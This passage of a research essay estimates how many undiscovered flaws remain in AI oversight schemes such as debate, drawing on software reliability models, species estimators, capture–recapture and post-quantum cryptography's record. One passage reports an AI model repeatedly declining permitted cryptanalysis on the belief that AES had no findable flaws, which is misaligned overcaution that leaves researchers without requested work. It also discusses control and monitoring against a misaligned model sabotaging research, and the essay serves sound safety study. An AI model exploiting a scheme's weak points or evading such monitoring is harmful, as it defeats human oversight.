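| What someone believes about the total beforehand | Expected to remain after 0 finds | After 2 finds | After 6 finds |
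|---|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| It is Poisson with a mean of exactly 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| It is Poisson with an uncertain mean, around 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

In the bottom row, the person expected to find two problems, so finding two leaves the expected remainder at two. After finding six, the person would think it likely that the scheme has more problems than they had thought, and after finding none, that it has fewer. This effect is weaker when the person starts out more certain. With a shape of 200 and a rate of 50, the mean is still 4, but the person is almost certain of it, and six finds raise the expected remainder only to 2.04.

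This is the central result, and the bottom row is the closest of the three to oversight research. But the result assumes that *p* is known. Suppose the mean total is known to be 8, but the detection probability is equally likely to be 25% or 75%. If two problems are found, the search was probably weak, and the expected number remaining is 5.4. If six are found, the search was probably good, and the expected number remaining is 2.3.

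A large number of finds can mean that there are many problems or that researchers are good at finding them, and the count alone is not enough to tell which. Software engineers and ecologists face the same difficulty and use three other kinds of evidence: whether new finds are slowing down, how often the same thing is found again, and how much the finds of separate searchers overlap.

### Whether finds are slowing down

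Software reliability growth models estimate how many faults remain in a program from how quickly testers find them. One of the best known is the Jelinski–Moranda model. As *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) describes it, all faults are equally likely to turn up, and testers fix each one immediately, which leaves one fewer. The rate at which the *i*th fault turns up is

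λᵢ = φ(*N* − (*i* − 1)),

where *N* is the original number of faults and φ is the rate for a single fault. If a program starts with ten faults and φ is 0.1 per week, testers wait one week on average for the first fault and ten weeks for the last.

The Goel–Okumoto model has the same curve, but its *N* is the expected number of faults, whereas *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) describes the Jelinski–Moranda total as known and fixed. That is the difference between the top two rows of the last table. In the Goel–Okumoto model, testers should have found

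*u*(*t*) = *N*(1 − e^(−φ*t*))

faults by time *t*. In practice they don't know *N*, so they estimate it from the data.

Two equal blocks of effort are enough to estimate how many faults remain, if testers find the same share of the faults present at the start of each block. The number found in the second block divided by the number found in the first is then the share that testers miss in each block. If they find 6 faults and then 3, they miss half each time. There were therefore 12 faults at the start, and 3 remain after the testers have found 9. In general, if testers find *n*₁ faults and then *n*₂, the number remaining is *n*₂² / (*n*₁ − *n*₂).

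| Finds in two equal blocks | Share that survives a block | Estimated total | Estimated to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, then 3 | 1/2 | 12 | 3 |
| 6, then 4 | 2/3 | 18 | 8 |
| 6, then 5 | 5/6 | 36 | 25 |
| 6, then 6 | All | No limit | No limit |

Finding two more problems in the second block raises the estimate from 3 to 25. With numbers this small, luck or a disagreement about what counts as a separate problem could easily produce a difference of two.

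The same calculation is possible for the six problems with the original debate scheme. Researchers recognised three in the first half of the period from May 2018 to December 2026, all of them in 2020, and three in the second half. If effort was the same in both halves, finds aren't slowing at all and the model sets no limit on the total. But effort probably grew, and the answer is extremely sensitive to how much:

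- with equal effort in the two halves, the model gives no limit;
- with 1.5 times as much in the second half, it gives 4.7 remaining;
- with twice as much, 1.9;
- with three times as much, 0.6.

Nobody seems to have measured how much effort went into looking for problems with debate. Leaving out early finds also affects the estimate, because these models count every fault from the first day. Adding just the difficulty with random processes would change the counts to 4 and then 3, and with equal effort the estimated number of remaining problems would drop from unlimited to 9.

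The model can also be checked against the past. In April 2025, someone could have split the time since May 2018 into two equal blocks and counted three finds in the first and none in the second. The model would have estimated that no problems remained, but researchers recognised three more problems with debate over the next thirteen months. Dating ELK to the report of December 2021 instead would have changed the counts to two and one, and the estimate to one remaining, which is still too low. Fewer people may have been looking in the years between; Barnes, for example, had left debate research by April 2021. But someone using the model in 2025 would have had no good way to correct for that.

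The six finds came in two bursts, one in 2020 and one in 2025 and 2026, with more than four years between them. In 2020, researchers were running debates between people and inventing counterexamples on paper. In 2025, they began writing out whole safety arguments. Each new method seems to have revealed problems that earlier methods had missed or set aside. A slowdown may therefore only show that researchers have found most of the problems that one method can reveal.

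*Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), which uses software reliability models to forecast failures of machine-learning services, lists the assumptions of the Jelinski–Moranda model: all failures are equally likely, independent and equally severe, the software runs in tests as it does in production, and engineers correct faults instantly without introducing new ones. All of these are doubtful for oversight. The assumption that corrections introduce no new faults is false, since prover-estimator debate dealt with obfuscated arguments by adding the stability condition but let the trick with ambiguous words back in.

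Some models relax the assumption of independence. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) describes Ohba's argument that faults depend on one another because the parts of a program do. The number of finds then follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then faster, then slow again:

*m*(*t*) = *n*[1 − (1 + φ*t*) e^(−φ*t*)],

where *n* is the total number of faults. Finds of 3 and then 6 make no sense in the Goel–Okumoto model, but here they imply a total of about 38, with 29 still to find. Debate may well be like this. Obfuscated arguments became important only after new rules had blocked simpler tricks, and something else may be waiting behind obfuscated arguments.

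The same work also describes a model by Musa and Okumoto in which the expected number of finds grows with the logarithm of time and never levels off. Fitted to 6 finds in the first block and 5 in the second, it predicts about 4.3 in the third, whereas the Goel–Okumoto model predicts about 4.2. By the tenth block, the predictions are still close, at 2.1 and 1.2. But under the Goel–Okumoto model 25 faults remain after the second block, while the Musa–Okumoto model has no finite total. A handful of finds can't show which model is right.

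### How often the same thing turns up again

Ecologists rarely find every species in a forest, so they use how often they see each one to estimate what they have missed. The Good–Turing estimator says that the probability that the next observation will be of a new species is about

*U* = *f*₁ / *n*,

where *n* is the number of observations and *f*₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. To see why, take one observation away at random and ask whether its species still appears among the rest. It doesn't if that observation was the only one of its kind, and the chance of picking such an observation is *f*₁/*n*.

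*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software to look for bugs. Each input counts as an individual, and the path it takes through the software can count as its species. If a million inputs have included 20 paths that only one input took, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 20 in a million. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that if no input has exposed an error so far, this estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next one will.

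Böhme tested the estimators on six programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total. The fuzzer chose new inputs partly based on the results of earlier ones, which breaks the assumption of random sampling. The estimates still became less biased and more precise as inputs accumulated. His explanation is that the information about unseen species comes from the rare ones, because unseen species are presumably rarer still.

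These methods don't work on the table of seven problems. Each problem has one row and so counts as seen once, which makes the estimator give a probability of 7/7 that the next find will be new. This result is meaningless because researchers publish a problem once, and someone who runs into it again has no reason to write a paper about it.

The prize contest on eliciting latent knowledge is the best substitute, because many people worked on the same task and the Alignment Research Center grouped their proposals into families. The center credited 29 entries to six prize-winning families, with 16, 6, 3, 2, 1 and 1 entries. Two families have a single entry, so by the Good–Turing estimate, one more prize-winning entry from the same sort of people would have had roughly a 2/29, or 7%, chance of starting a new family.

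Ecologists also use these counts to estimate how many species they missed. A common formula is *f*₁² / (2*f*₂), where *f*₂ is the number of species seen exactly twice. Here it gives 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 missing families. A version for small samples, *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) / (2(*f*₂ + 1)), gives 0.5. Both figures suggest that the contest had collected nearly all the ideas its entrants were likely to have.

The counts support this estimate only weakly. The Alignment Research Center described a seventh prize-winning family without naming anyone who entered it. If it had one entry, the estimate rises to 3/30, or 10%. The families also cover only about 90% of the 197 submissions, and the remaining 20 or so likely include the most unusual ideas.

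Deciding which family a proposal belonged to also took judgement. One family contains proposals to limit which parts of the predictor a reporter can use, and the center needed three counterexamples for it, depending on whether the parts were chosen by the reporter, fixed in advance or picked at random. Someone else might have counted these as three families. In the comments, one entrant thought that his proposal had been put in the family that rewards sensitive reporters, and that the counterexample there didn't apply. The person who replied put it in a different family but later admitted to misremembering the proposal.

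The entries weren't independent either. People had read the same report, which pulled them towards the same ideas, but the Alignment Research Center required later entries to deal with any counterexample it had already posted, which pushed them towards new ones. There is no obvious way to tell which effect was stronger. Böhme's fuzzer had a similar problem but a much larger sample, so we can infer little about 29 entries from the consistency he found.

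Even a perfectly accurate figure would only give the chance of a new family of *solutions* to a known problem. It couldn't be used to estimate how many problems remain unknown, since the contest didn't ask people to look for new problems.

Good–Turing also estimates the chance of finding something new only for observations made the same way as the earlier ones. A debater trained to win will look for whatever the judge can't handle, which isn't how a fuzzer or a contest entrant chooses what to try. A weakness that random testing would hit once in a million tries could therefore come up constantly.

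### How much separate searchers overlap

The last method, capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch some animals, mark them and release them, then count how many animals in a second catch have marks. Software engineers apply the method by having people inspect the same document separately.

Suppose that one team finds 8 problems, another finds 6, and 4 of these are the same. The second team found 4 of the first team's 8, so it seems to find about half of what exists. Its 6 problems should then be about half of the total, which makes 12. The general formula is

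*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each team found and *m* is the number they share. Together the teams found 10 different problems, so about 2 remain. If they had shared only 2, the estimated total would be 24 and they would have missed half of it.

Estimating how many problems remain from two teams' findings requires knowing which problems each team found alone and which both found, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) sets out. That paper's own method doesn't need the overlap, but it estimates a rate of defects across many separate items, and there are only a few oversight schemes. Two teams are also rather few, since *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four inspectors.

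The simple formula gives answers that are too low when some problems are much harder to find than others. For example, a scheme might have 10 easy problems, each of which a team finds 70% of the time, and 30 hard ones, each of which a team finds 5% of the time. On average, each of two teams finds 8.5 problems, and about 5 of these are found by both, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of about 14.5. Together the teams have found 12, so they would conclude that 2 or 3 are left, when there are 28.

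More elaborate versions allow for this. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), about software that many outsiders test at once, sorts the models by whether they allow for bugs that differ in how easy they are to detect and testers who differ in ability. In its worked example, six batches of reports contain 12 different bugs, 7 of which appear in only one batch. A model that allows for both differences predicts 24 bugs in all. These models do better, but none can account for bugs that testers have no chance of finding, because those bugs leave no trace in the data.

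Oversight research has no usable overlap data. The group around Christiano in 2020 and UK AISI in 2025 and 2026 could be treated as two teams, but each recognised three of the problems with debate and they share none, so the formula divides by zero. There is no overlap because AISI's researchers had read the earlier work and saw no point in finding the same problems again.

Overlap between reviewers' findings would be hard to interpret even if someone recorded it. Researchers who trained on the same papers will tend to notice the same problems, which makes the search look more complete than it is. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Almost any number of them could have reviewed the theory and agreed. AI agents with the same weights and training data have the same weakness. A thousand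 of them searching a protocol for flaws may be worth far fewer than a thousand independent reviewers, and their agreement that no flaws remain would be weak evidence.

### What range the record can support

Counting problems also treats them all as equally bad. Cross-examination dealt with ambiguous words soon after researchers found the problem, but nobody has fully solved obfuscated arguments in six years. Debate may be fine if ten problems like ambiguity remain, but one more like obfuscated arguments could rule it out for the questions that matter most. There is no good reason to think that hard-to-find problems are mild, so the estimates below cover only the number of problems, not their severity.

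With that caveat, the formula for an uncertain mean gives a rough range. The table uses four and seven for the number of problems found (*k*), because either count is reasonable, and three values for the detection probability (*p*). Its lower half assumes almost no prior view of how many problems to expect. The formula then becomes *k*(1−*p*)/*p*, so if research finds half of all problems, the estimate is that as many remain as have been found.

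| Prior view and number of finds | Remaining if *p* = 25% | If *p* = 50% | If *p* = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean total around 4, four finds | 6 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Mean total around 4, seven finds | 9 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Almost no prior view, four finds | 12 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Almost no prior view, seven finds | 21 | 7 | 2.3 |

The expected number of serious conceptual problems still to be found is therefore between about one and about twenty. Dividing the known problems more finely, into 13 or more, would raise these estimates, but the prior should then change too, because someone who counts this way should also expect more problems.

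Both ends of the range are uncertain. The record doesn't rule out a detection probability below 25%, which would take the estimate above twenty. An estimate close to zero would mean that researchers had found nearly every problem, which is hard to reconcile with the bursts of 2020 and 2025, when they found several problems within about a year by looking in a new way. The evidence suggests that a few more problems remain, and possibly many more, but it doesn't support a much more precise estimate.

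Most of the width comes from the detection probability, and we can at least measure something like it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests an exercise in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in research papers and another team, with AI help, tries to catch them. The share caught would be a detection probability for errors of that kind. It would probably be too high, because planted errors may be easier to spot than a flaw in an idea that everyone believes. But if the second team caught only a third of them, that would be a solid reason to reject the right-hand column of the table.

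## How long flaws stay hidden in cryptography, mathematics and software

Seven late-found problems, nearly all from the same small group of researchers, are too few to estimate how often a scheme examined by experts has a serious flaw. Cryptography, mathematics and software engineering have longer records. In all three, experts sometimes find nothing wrong with a design or proof and begin to rely on it, and then somebody finds a flaw years later.

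### Encryption schemes that passed review

In 2017 the US standards agency, NIST, published 69 complete submissions to a competition for post-quantum cryptography (encryption and digital signatures that should withstand quantum computers). In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) counted how many researchers had broken by November 2023. He called a scheme broken if its smallest proposed version was publicly known to be easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher, and counted unclear cases as unbroken.

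| Group of submissions | Number | Broken by November 2023 | Share | Share if four related schemes count as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All complete submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% | 45% |
| Still unbroken after the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% | 20% |
| Selected by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% | 28% |

The middle row matters most here because those 48 schemes had already survived about a year of public review. Researchers broke a quarter of them over nearly five more years. The last column accounts for four schemes with similar mathematics that researchers broke at the same time.

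NIST's own judgement didn't help, since it kept 10 of the 12 schemes that later failed but only 18 of the other 36. Bernstein calculates that choosing at random would do this badly less than 1% of the time, though he warns that the calculation treats the failures as independent. He suggests that NIST may have favoured fast schemes, which may be less secure. He is a persistent critic of NIST, but his tallies are easy to check because he lists every scheme.

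"Broken" covers both practical and theoretical attacks. Somebody demonstrated a working attack for at least five of the 12 later failures, but breaking two others would take an estimated 2^97 or so operations, far more than anyone could carry out. Some unbroken schemes may have survived only because few people tried to attack them. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) point out in *CryptanalysisBench* that schemes eliminated early in a competition tend to get little attention.

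One of the ten failures among NIST's selections was SIKE. It uses a method that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011, in which two people, Alice and Bob, agree on a secret key by taking secret walks through an enormous network of elliptic curves. Each link in the network is a way of turning one curve into another. Alice and Bob start at the same curve, walk along random links and publish the curves where they end up. Each then takes another walk from the other's endpoint, and both arrive at the same curve, which becomes their key. To make the second walks meet, they also have to publish extra information about their routes.

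Researchers had found attacks on special cases, listed in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023), but none that threatened SIKE itself. NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round on 5 July 2022. On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru revealed an attack that broke the weakest version in 62 minutes and the strongest in just under a day.

According to Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022), Decru had been trying to extend the method. When that failed, he suspected his approach might work as an attack instead. He and Castryck came across a 1997 theorem by Ernst Kani about surfaces related to pairs of elliptic curves. Combined with the extra information, it let them recover Alice's walk one step at a time. Once they realised the theorem applied, the attack took them a day or two.

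The theorem was 14 years old when the scheme appeared, and the scheme included the extra information from the start, but it took eleven more years for anyone to connect the theorem to that information. Kristin Lauter, who had helped develop this branch of cryptography and had also worked on such surfaces, told Quanta Magazine "shame on me" for not thinking of it. ELK has a similar history, since MIRI researchers had discussed the underlying problem before anyone proposed the oversight schemes.

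Systems can also fail gradually. Craig Gentry's 2009 system for computing on encrypted data has more than 14,000 citations. Bernstein pointed out weaknesses in the underlying mathematical problems in 2014, and others developed the ideas further, according to his cr.yp.to blog post *Understanding lattice risks* (2026). By 2025 there was a detailed quantum attack on the system in its standard form. A large number of citations evidently doesn't mean that many people have tried to break a system.

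### Kempe's proof and the missing error rate

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions always differ. Mathematicians generally accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood found a mistake.

Kempe started from the fact that every map has a region with at most five neighbours. He removed that region, coloured the rest of the map with four colours, and put the region back. If its neighbours used only three colours, the fourth was free. If they used all four, he freed one by swapping two colours in part of the map. For example, he could start from a blue neighbour and swap blue and green throughout the chain of blue and green regions connected to it, which can't give two neighbouring regions the same colour.

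One swap is enough when a region has four neighbours. With five, Kempe sometimes needed two swaps, blue with green in one chain and blue with yellow in another. Each swap is safe by itself, but a green region in the first chain may border a yellow region in the second, and making both swaps turns both regions blue. Heawood gave a map on which this happens.

The four color theorem was true despite the flaw in Kempe's proof, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using a computer and a far longer argument. Kempe's readers had apparently checked that each swap worked without checking that the swaps worked together. Debate may be open to the same kind of mistake, since researchers have not yet combined cross-examination with prover-estimator debate.

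Nobody seems to have rechecked a random sample of published proofs to measure how often they are wrong. Collections of famous errors can't provide a rate because they leave out the proofs that were right. Bernstein similarly complains that a survey of failed "provably secure" schemes doesn't count how many other schemes failed or how many schemes of each type there were.

Cryptography has some recent examples of hidden flaws. In 2021 the cryptographer Chris Peikert highlighted a claim that a security proof for lattice encryption, which hides data in many-dimensional grids, applied from dimension 1,460 upwards. According to the cr.yp.to blog, Joel Gärtner pointed out in 2023 that the claim confused an approximate problem with a harder exact one. Gärtner's complete proof needs a dimension well above 10,000. Fluri and colleagues report an error in the security proof of KINDI, one of the 36 competition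 entries that Bernstein had counted as unbroken. The AI model Claude Mythos 5 exposed the error in 2026 by finding an attack, about nine years after NIST published the scheme.

The error in the main theorem of prover-estimator debate took thirteen months to correct, which doesn't look unusual beside these cases. But people remember such cases because they are striking, so we could learn little about proofs in general from their average lag.

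### How long software flaws survive

Software has much better data because developers keep every past version of a program, so researchers can look up when a flaw first appeared. Ozment and Schechter did this in *Milk or Wine* for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. They started with the version released in May 1998, by which time the developers had already done an extensive security audit.

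Over the next seven and a half years, people reported 140 vulnerabilities, and 87 of them (62%) had been there from the start. Half of those 87 took at least 2.6 years to be found. The true median is higher, because this figure leaves out flaws that nobody had found yet.

Reports of the original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. If people searched equally hard in both halves, the two-block calculation used earlier for debate gives about 26 flaws remaining. Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability models, and only Musa's logarithmic model predicted the data acceptably. They used it to estimate that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws. That percentage is hard to interpret because the model has no finite total number of flaws.

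They had no data on how many people were looking or how hard, so part of the fall could reflect less searching. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people fixing vulnerabilities at Mozilla was proportional to the number of fixes. This makes a count of flaws found harder to trust on its own, though it doesn't prove that effort drives discovery, since more flaws also give more people something to fix.

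In an earlier analysis, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate for long periods. Only one of the four systems he studied showed a decline, and that decline had other possible explanations. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and concluded that both became more secure with age. On balance, a well-maintained program probably does run short of easily found flaws, but slowly.

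Estimates of how long a typical flaw survives vary by a factor of about six:

- *What Happens When We Fuzz?* cites a large 2017 study by Li and Paxson in which the typical project had a median of 438 days for security bugs, and longer for other bugs.
- *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a report by the software platform GitHub, gives about four years, but says its method probably overstates the time.
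- The same report cites an estimate of five years for flaws known only to the hackers who can exploit them.
- For curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the median is over seven years, according to daily.dev's *A twenty five years old curl bug*.

A bug in curl went unnoticed for almost 25 years. It could affect users who kept passwords in a file and told curl to follow redirects from one site to another. If the file listed the second site without a password, curl could send that site the password for the first. The mistake was in the program's logic, and automated tests would have caught it only if somebody had thought to test that combination.

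More users and contributors don't necessarily shorten the time flaws persist. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) found that vulnerabilities in open-source packages were persisting longer even as the packages' communities grew.

### Possibilities that nobody considered

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford builds a general argument on this sort of failure. He observes that scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they have thought of. He argues that it often wasn't. Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each proposed a theory of heredity, and each failed to think of serious alternatives that fitted the evidence of the time and that later scientists took up. If scientists have repeatedly missed such alternatives, today's scientists are probably missing some too.

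Stanford's evidence is about how well people search for alternatives, so it is directly relevant to the detection probability. Stanford's argument differs from the older one that current theories are probably false because most past ones were.

Michael Devitt and others reply that scientific methods have improved, so past failures are a poor guide. Stanford answers that modern funding and peer review may make scientists less likely to explore unusual ideas. Another reply is that his examples concern individuals, while a whole community considers far more possibilities than any one member. Defenders of science also point out that new theories often keep the parts of old ones that made them successful, so scientists can miss the better theory and still be right about a good deal. For example, Augustin-Jean Fresnel's equations for reflected light remained in use after physicists abandoned the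 aether.

These replies are weaker for oversight, because the community is small and its members read the same papers. Being mostly right also gives less protection, because a system trained against a scheme may find the one case that its designers got wrong. The debate safety case depends on the kind of inference that Stanford criticises, because it assumes that its list of problems is complete. His argument gives no rate, though, and a few episodes from the history of biology aren't enough to estimate one.

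### Old flaws that AI systems have found

In 2026, AI systems began finding flaws that years of expert review had missed. On 14 May, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) announced that HAWK, a digital signature scheme in a later NIST competition, had passed 18 months of evaluation. In June, Anthropic sent HAWK's designers an attack that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Finding it took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The researcher who guided the model was not an expert in lattice cryptography and gave mostly organisational advice.

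The attack reduced the expected number of operations needed to break a small version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long for the same security, which removes much of its appeal.

It is unclear how much time this saved, because people might well have found the flaw soon without AI. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme. Daan van Gent, who had been working towards an attack with a colleague, told Universiteit Leiden (2026) that they had been one modest step away.

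The evidence extends beyond HAWK. Fluri and colleagues gave five models 142 schemes with no known practical attack, and each model broke between 6 and 12 of them at full strength. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to find failures in eight published constructions. All of these failures were one level above the hard problem that was supposed to make the construction secure, so a construction could be insecure even if its designers were right about that problem.

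The average age of newly found flaws may rise at first, even if AI shortens lags. In April 2026, ai × security's *OpenBSD ftpd* (2026) reported using an OpenAI coding model to find a 29-year-old bug in OpenBSD. The bug would have been present throughout Ozment and Schechter's study. This is weak evidence, since it is a blog post about one bug. Better tools first find flaws that earlier searches missed, and these are old. Average lags should fall only later, as the same tools check new designs.

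People can use an AI system's finding sooner when it is easy to check. The HAWK attack runs on a computer, so it is easy to confirm that it works. Mythos also improved a purely theoretical attack on a weakened version of AES. Mythos found the improvement in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident that it was correct. Before that, Claude had repeatedly declined to look, on the grounds that AES was too well studied to have any flaws that were easy to find. A model can apparently pick up a field's beliefs about where flaws are unlikely.

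In November, Anthropic reported a stronger result, a quantum attack on some of the structured lattice problems behind current post-quantum standards. For lattices of a fixed rank, the running time grows only as *n*^O(log *n*), where *n* measures the size of the structure. This is far slower than cryptographers had expected, and an independent reviewer quoted in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) called it a surprise in theory. In practice, according to a group of cryptographers in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest standard versions.

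CIRG also treats the absence of better attacks on unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence that these lattices are secure. It asks AI companies to report which attacks they tried, which systems withstood them and how much effort they spent, but oversight research lacks such records.

### Which field oversight research resembles

| Field | Skilled critics | What counts as a failure | Is there an adversary? | Do failures show up in use? |
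|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Many for leading schemes, few for the rest | An attack that costs less than a stated amount | Yes | Sometimes, but attackers may keep them secret |
| Mathematics | Few for most proofs | A step that doesn't follow | No | Rarely, and the theorem may be true anyway |
| Software | Many for popular programs | The program does something it shouldn't | Yes, for security flaws | Often |
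| Natural science | Many | A rival theory explains the evidence better | No | Often, as failed predictions |
| Oversight research | A small, closely connected group | Researchers often disagree | Yes, possibly one more capable than the critics | Hardly at all so far |

Cryptography is the strongest comparison to AI oversight because in both fields people have to judge a design before they rely on it, and an opponent will look for its weakest point. In both, a theorem can also be correct while the system built on it fails. Software would be a better match if companies used oversight schemes widely, because developers could then learn from failures in operation. Mathematics is the best guide to errors in the proofs about debate, but it has no measured error rate.

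The most useful figure is therefore the 20–25% of post-quantum schemes that survived a first round of review and then failed within about five years. If a new oversight protocol has gone a year without anyone finding a serious problem, it seems reasonable to start by assuming at least a one in four chance that somebody will find one in the next five years.

The true chance is probably higher, because cryptographers had more critics than oversight researchers have, a clear definition of success and attacks they could often test on a computer. Debate, iterated amplification and imitative generalisation all ran into serious problems within three years of publication. But a cryptographic scheme counts as broken if there is a single attack that takes little enough computation, whereas an oversight scheme might still be useful if training rarely finds its weak point. The comparison therefore fits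 the Alignment Research Center's worst-case standard better than the needs of a developer whose scheme only has to work on the models at hand.

Cryptographers also plan for flaws they haven't found. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that one can fail without exposing the data, and making individual schemes easy to replace. Combining debate with iterated amplification wouldn't give oversight researchers the same protection, because obfuscated arguments and the ELK problem affect both.

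## Adjusting forecasts of research success for problems not yet found

A forecast that an oversight scheme will work usually starts from known problems. The forecaster might estimate a 60% chance that researchers will deal with obfuscated arguments, ELK and judges' errors in time. That estimate leaves out the problems nobody has found yet, and a short formula gives a rough idea of how much they matter.

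Let *S* be the chance that researchers solve the known problems. Let *m* be the average number of unseen problems that would each ruin the scheme if they remained. Let *p* be the chance that researchers both find and answer any given one in time, which is a harder test than the detection probability, since that covers only finding. If the number of unseen fatal problems follows a Poisson distribution, the number that get past researchers is also Poisson, with a mean of *m*(1 − *p*). The chance that none get past is exp(−*m*(1 − *p*)), where exp(*x*) means e^*x*, so

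P(success) = *S* × exp(−*m*(1 − *p*)).

If the original forecast gives a 60% chance of success (*S* = 0.6), there are three unseen problems on average (*m* = 3), and researchers have a 70% chance of dealing with each one (*p* = 0.7), then an average of 0.9 problems get past them. The chance that none get past them is 41%, so the adjusted chance of success is 0.6 × 0.41, or about 24%. This is less than half the original forecast, even though researchers deal with 70% of the unseen problems, because missing one is enough to make the research fail.

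| Average number of unseen fatal problems | Success if *p* = 50% | If *p* = 70% | If *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 44% | 54% |
| 3 | 13% | 24% | 44% |
| 5 | 5% | 13% | 36% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 3% | 22% |

The record suggests that about one to twenty serious problems with debate and related schemes have not yet been found. Most of them probably aren't fatal, so *m* should be smaller than the total. If nine remain and a third of them are fatal, *m* is 3.

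### Not knowing how many there are

Nobody knows *m*, so a forecaster has to average the chance of success over the values *m* might have. If *m* is equally likely to be 1 or 5, the chance is 44% in the first case and 13% in the second, which averages to 29%. That is higher than the 24% chance when *m* is 3, the average of 1 and 5.

Uncertainty about the number of problems raises the result because the first few problems lower the chance of success the most. Going from three problems to one adds 20 percentage points, but going from three to five subtracts only 11, because the chance is already low and can't fall below zero. Uncertainty about *p* has the same effect. If *m* is 3 and *p* is equally likely to be 50% or 90%, the result is again 29%.

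This gain depends on the average staying at 3, but evidence that makes people less certain often moves the average too. If the higher value were 9 instead of 5, the chance of success would be back at 24%. The two kinds of uncertainty may also be correlated, because a subject that is hard to think clearly about could have many fatal problems and also make them hard to find. If *m* is 1 or 5 and *p* is 90% or 50%, the chance of success is 33% when the two vary independently and 30% when the high *m* always comes with the low *p*.

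The formula also helps forecasters decide how to react to a newly found problem. If researchers discover a fatal problem that they have an 80% chance of solving, it joins the known problems and *S* falls from 60% to 48%. How *m* changes depends on what the forecaster believed about the total.

| Belief about the total | *m* after the find | Chance of success (24% before) |
|---|---|---|
| It is fixed, so one fewer remains | 2 | 26% |
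| Its average is known, so the rest are unaffected | 3 | 20% |
| Its average is uncertain, so there are probably more than expected | 3.5 | 17% |

The same news can therefore raise or lower a forecast. The bottom row most closely resembles oversight research, so a new fatal problem should usually lower the forecast, unless the forecaster had expected several more by then.

### Partial failures and second lines of defence

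Treating every unsolved problem as fatal is sometimes too harsh. Prover-estimator debate gives no answer when the available arguments are unstable, but people could still use it for other questions. If each unsolved problem removes half of the remaining usefulness, the formula becomes *S* × exp(−*m*(1 − *p*) × 0.5), which gives an average usefulness of 38%. The chance that the scheme works on everything is still 24%. A developer who can keep to the questions where the scheme works may care more about its average usefulness. Someone who needs it for one particular job, such as checking a superhuman system's safety research, should care more about whether it works on that job.

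*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) argues that safety in most fields comes from adding many layers of precautions, and expects AI safety to be more like nuclear or aviation safety than like cryptography. If so, few unsolved problems would be fatal on their own. But nuclear and aviation engineers learned a lot from accidents, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that alignment researchers can't safely get such feedback, since a developer might discover a mistaken safety assessment only after deploying a dangerous system.

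Having a second scheme in reserve also helps, but how much depends on how many problems it shares with the first. The figures below are for two schemes that each have a 24% chance of working.

| Problems that affect both schemes | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Half of the unseen ones | 39% |
| All the unseen ones, but none of the known ones | 34% |
| All of them | 24% |

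Debate and iterated amplification are probably near the bottom of this table. The table also assumes that developers notice when the first scheme has failed, because otherwise they have no reason to switch.

Control, which means monitoring a model and restricting what it can do, is a different sort of reserve. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic in late 2025, describes control as a second layer of defence that makes it harder for a misaligned model to sabotage research. If monitoring caught half of all failures, the chance of an unnoticed failure would drop from 76% to 38%, but the oversight scheme would work no more often. Hubinger mainly hopes that control will provide more time. If the extra time raised *p* from 70% to 80%, the scheme's chance of working would rise from 24% to 33%.

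### The chance that an argument is itself wrong

A forecaster may have reasoned badly as well as missed a problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that this is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. With *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for a sound argument, the full chance is

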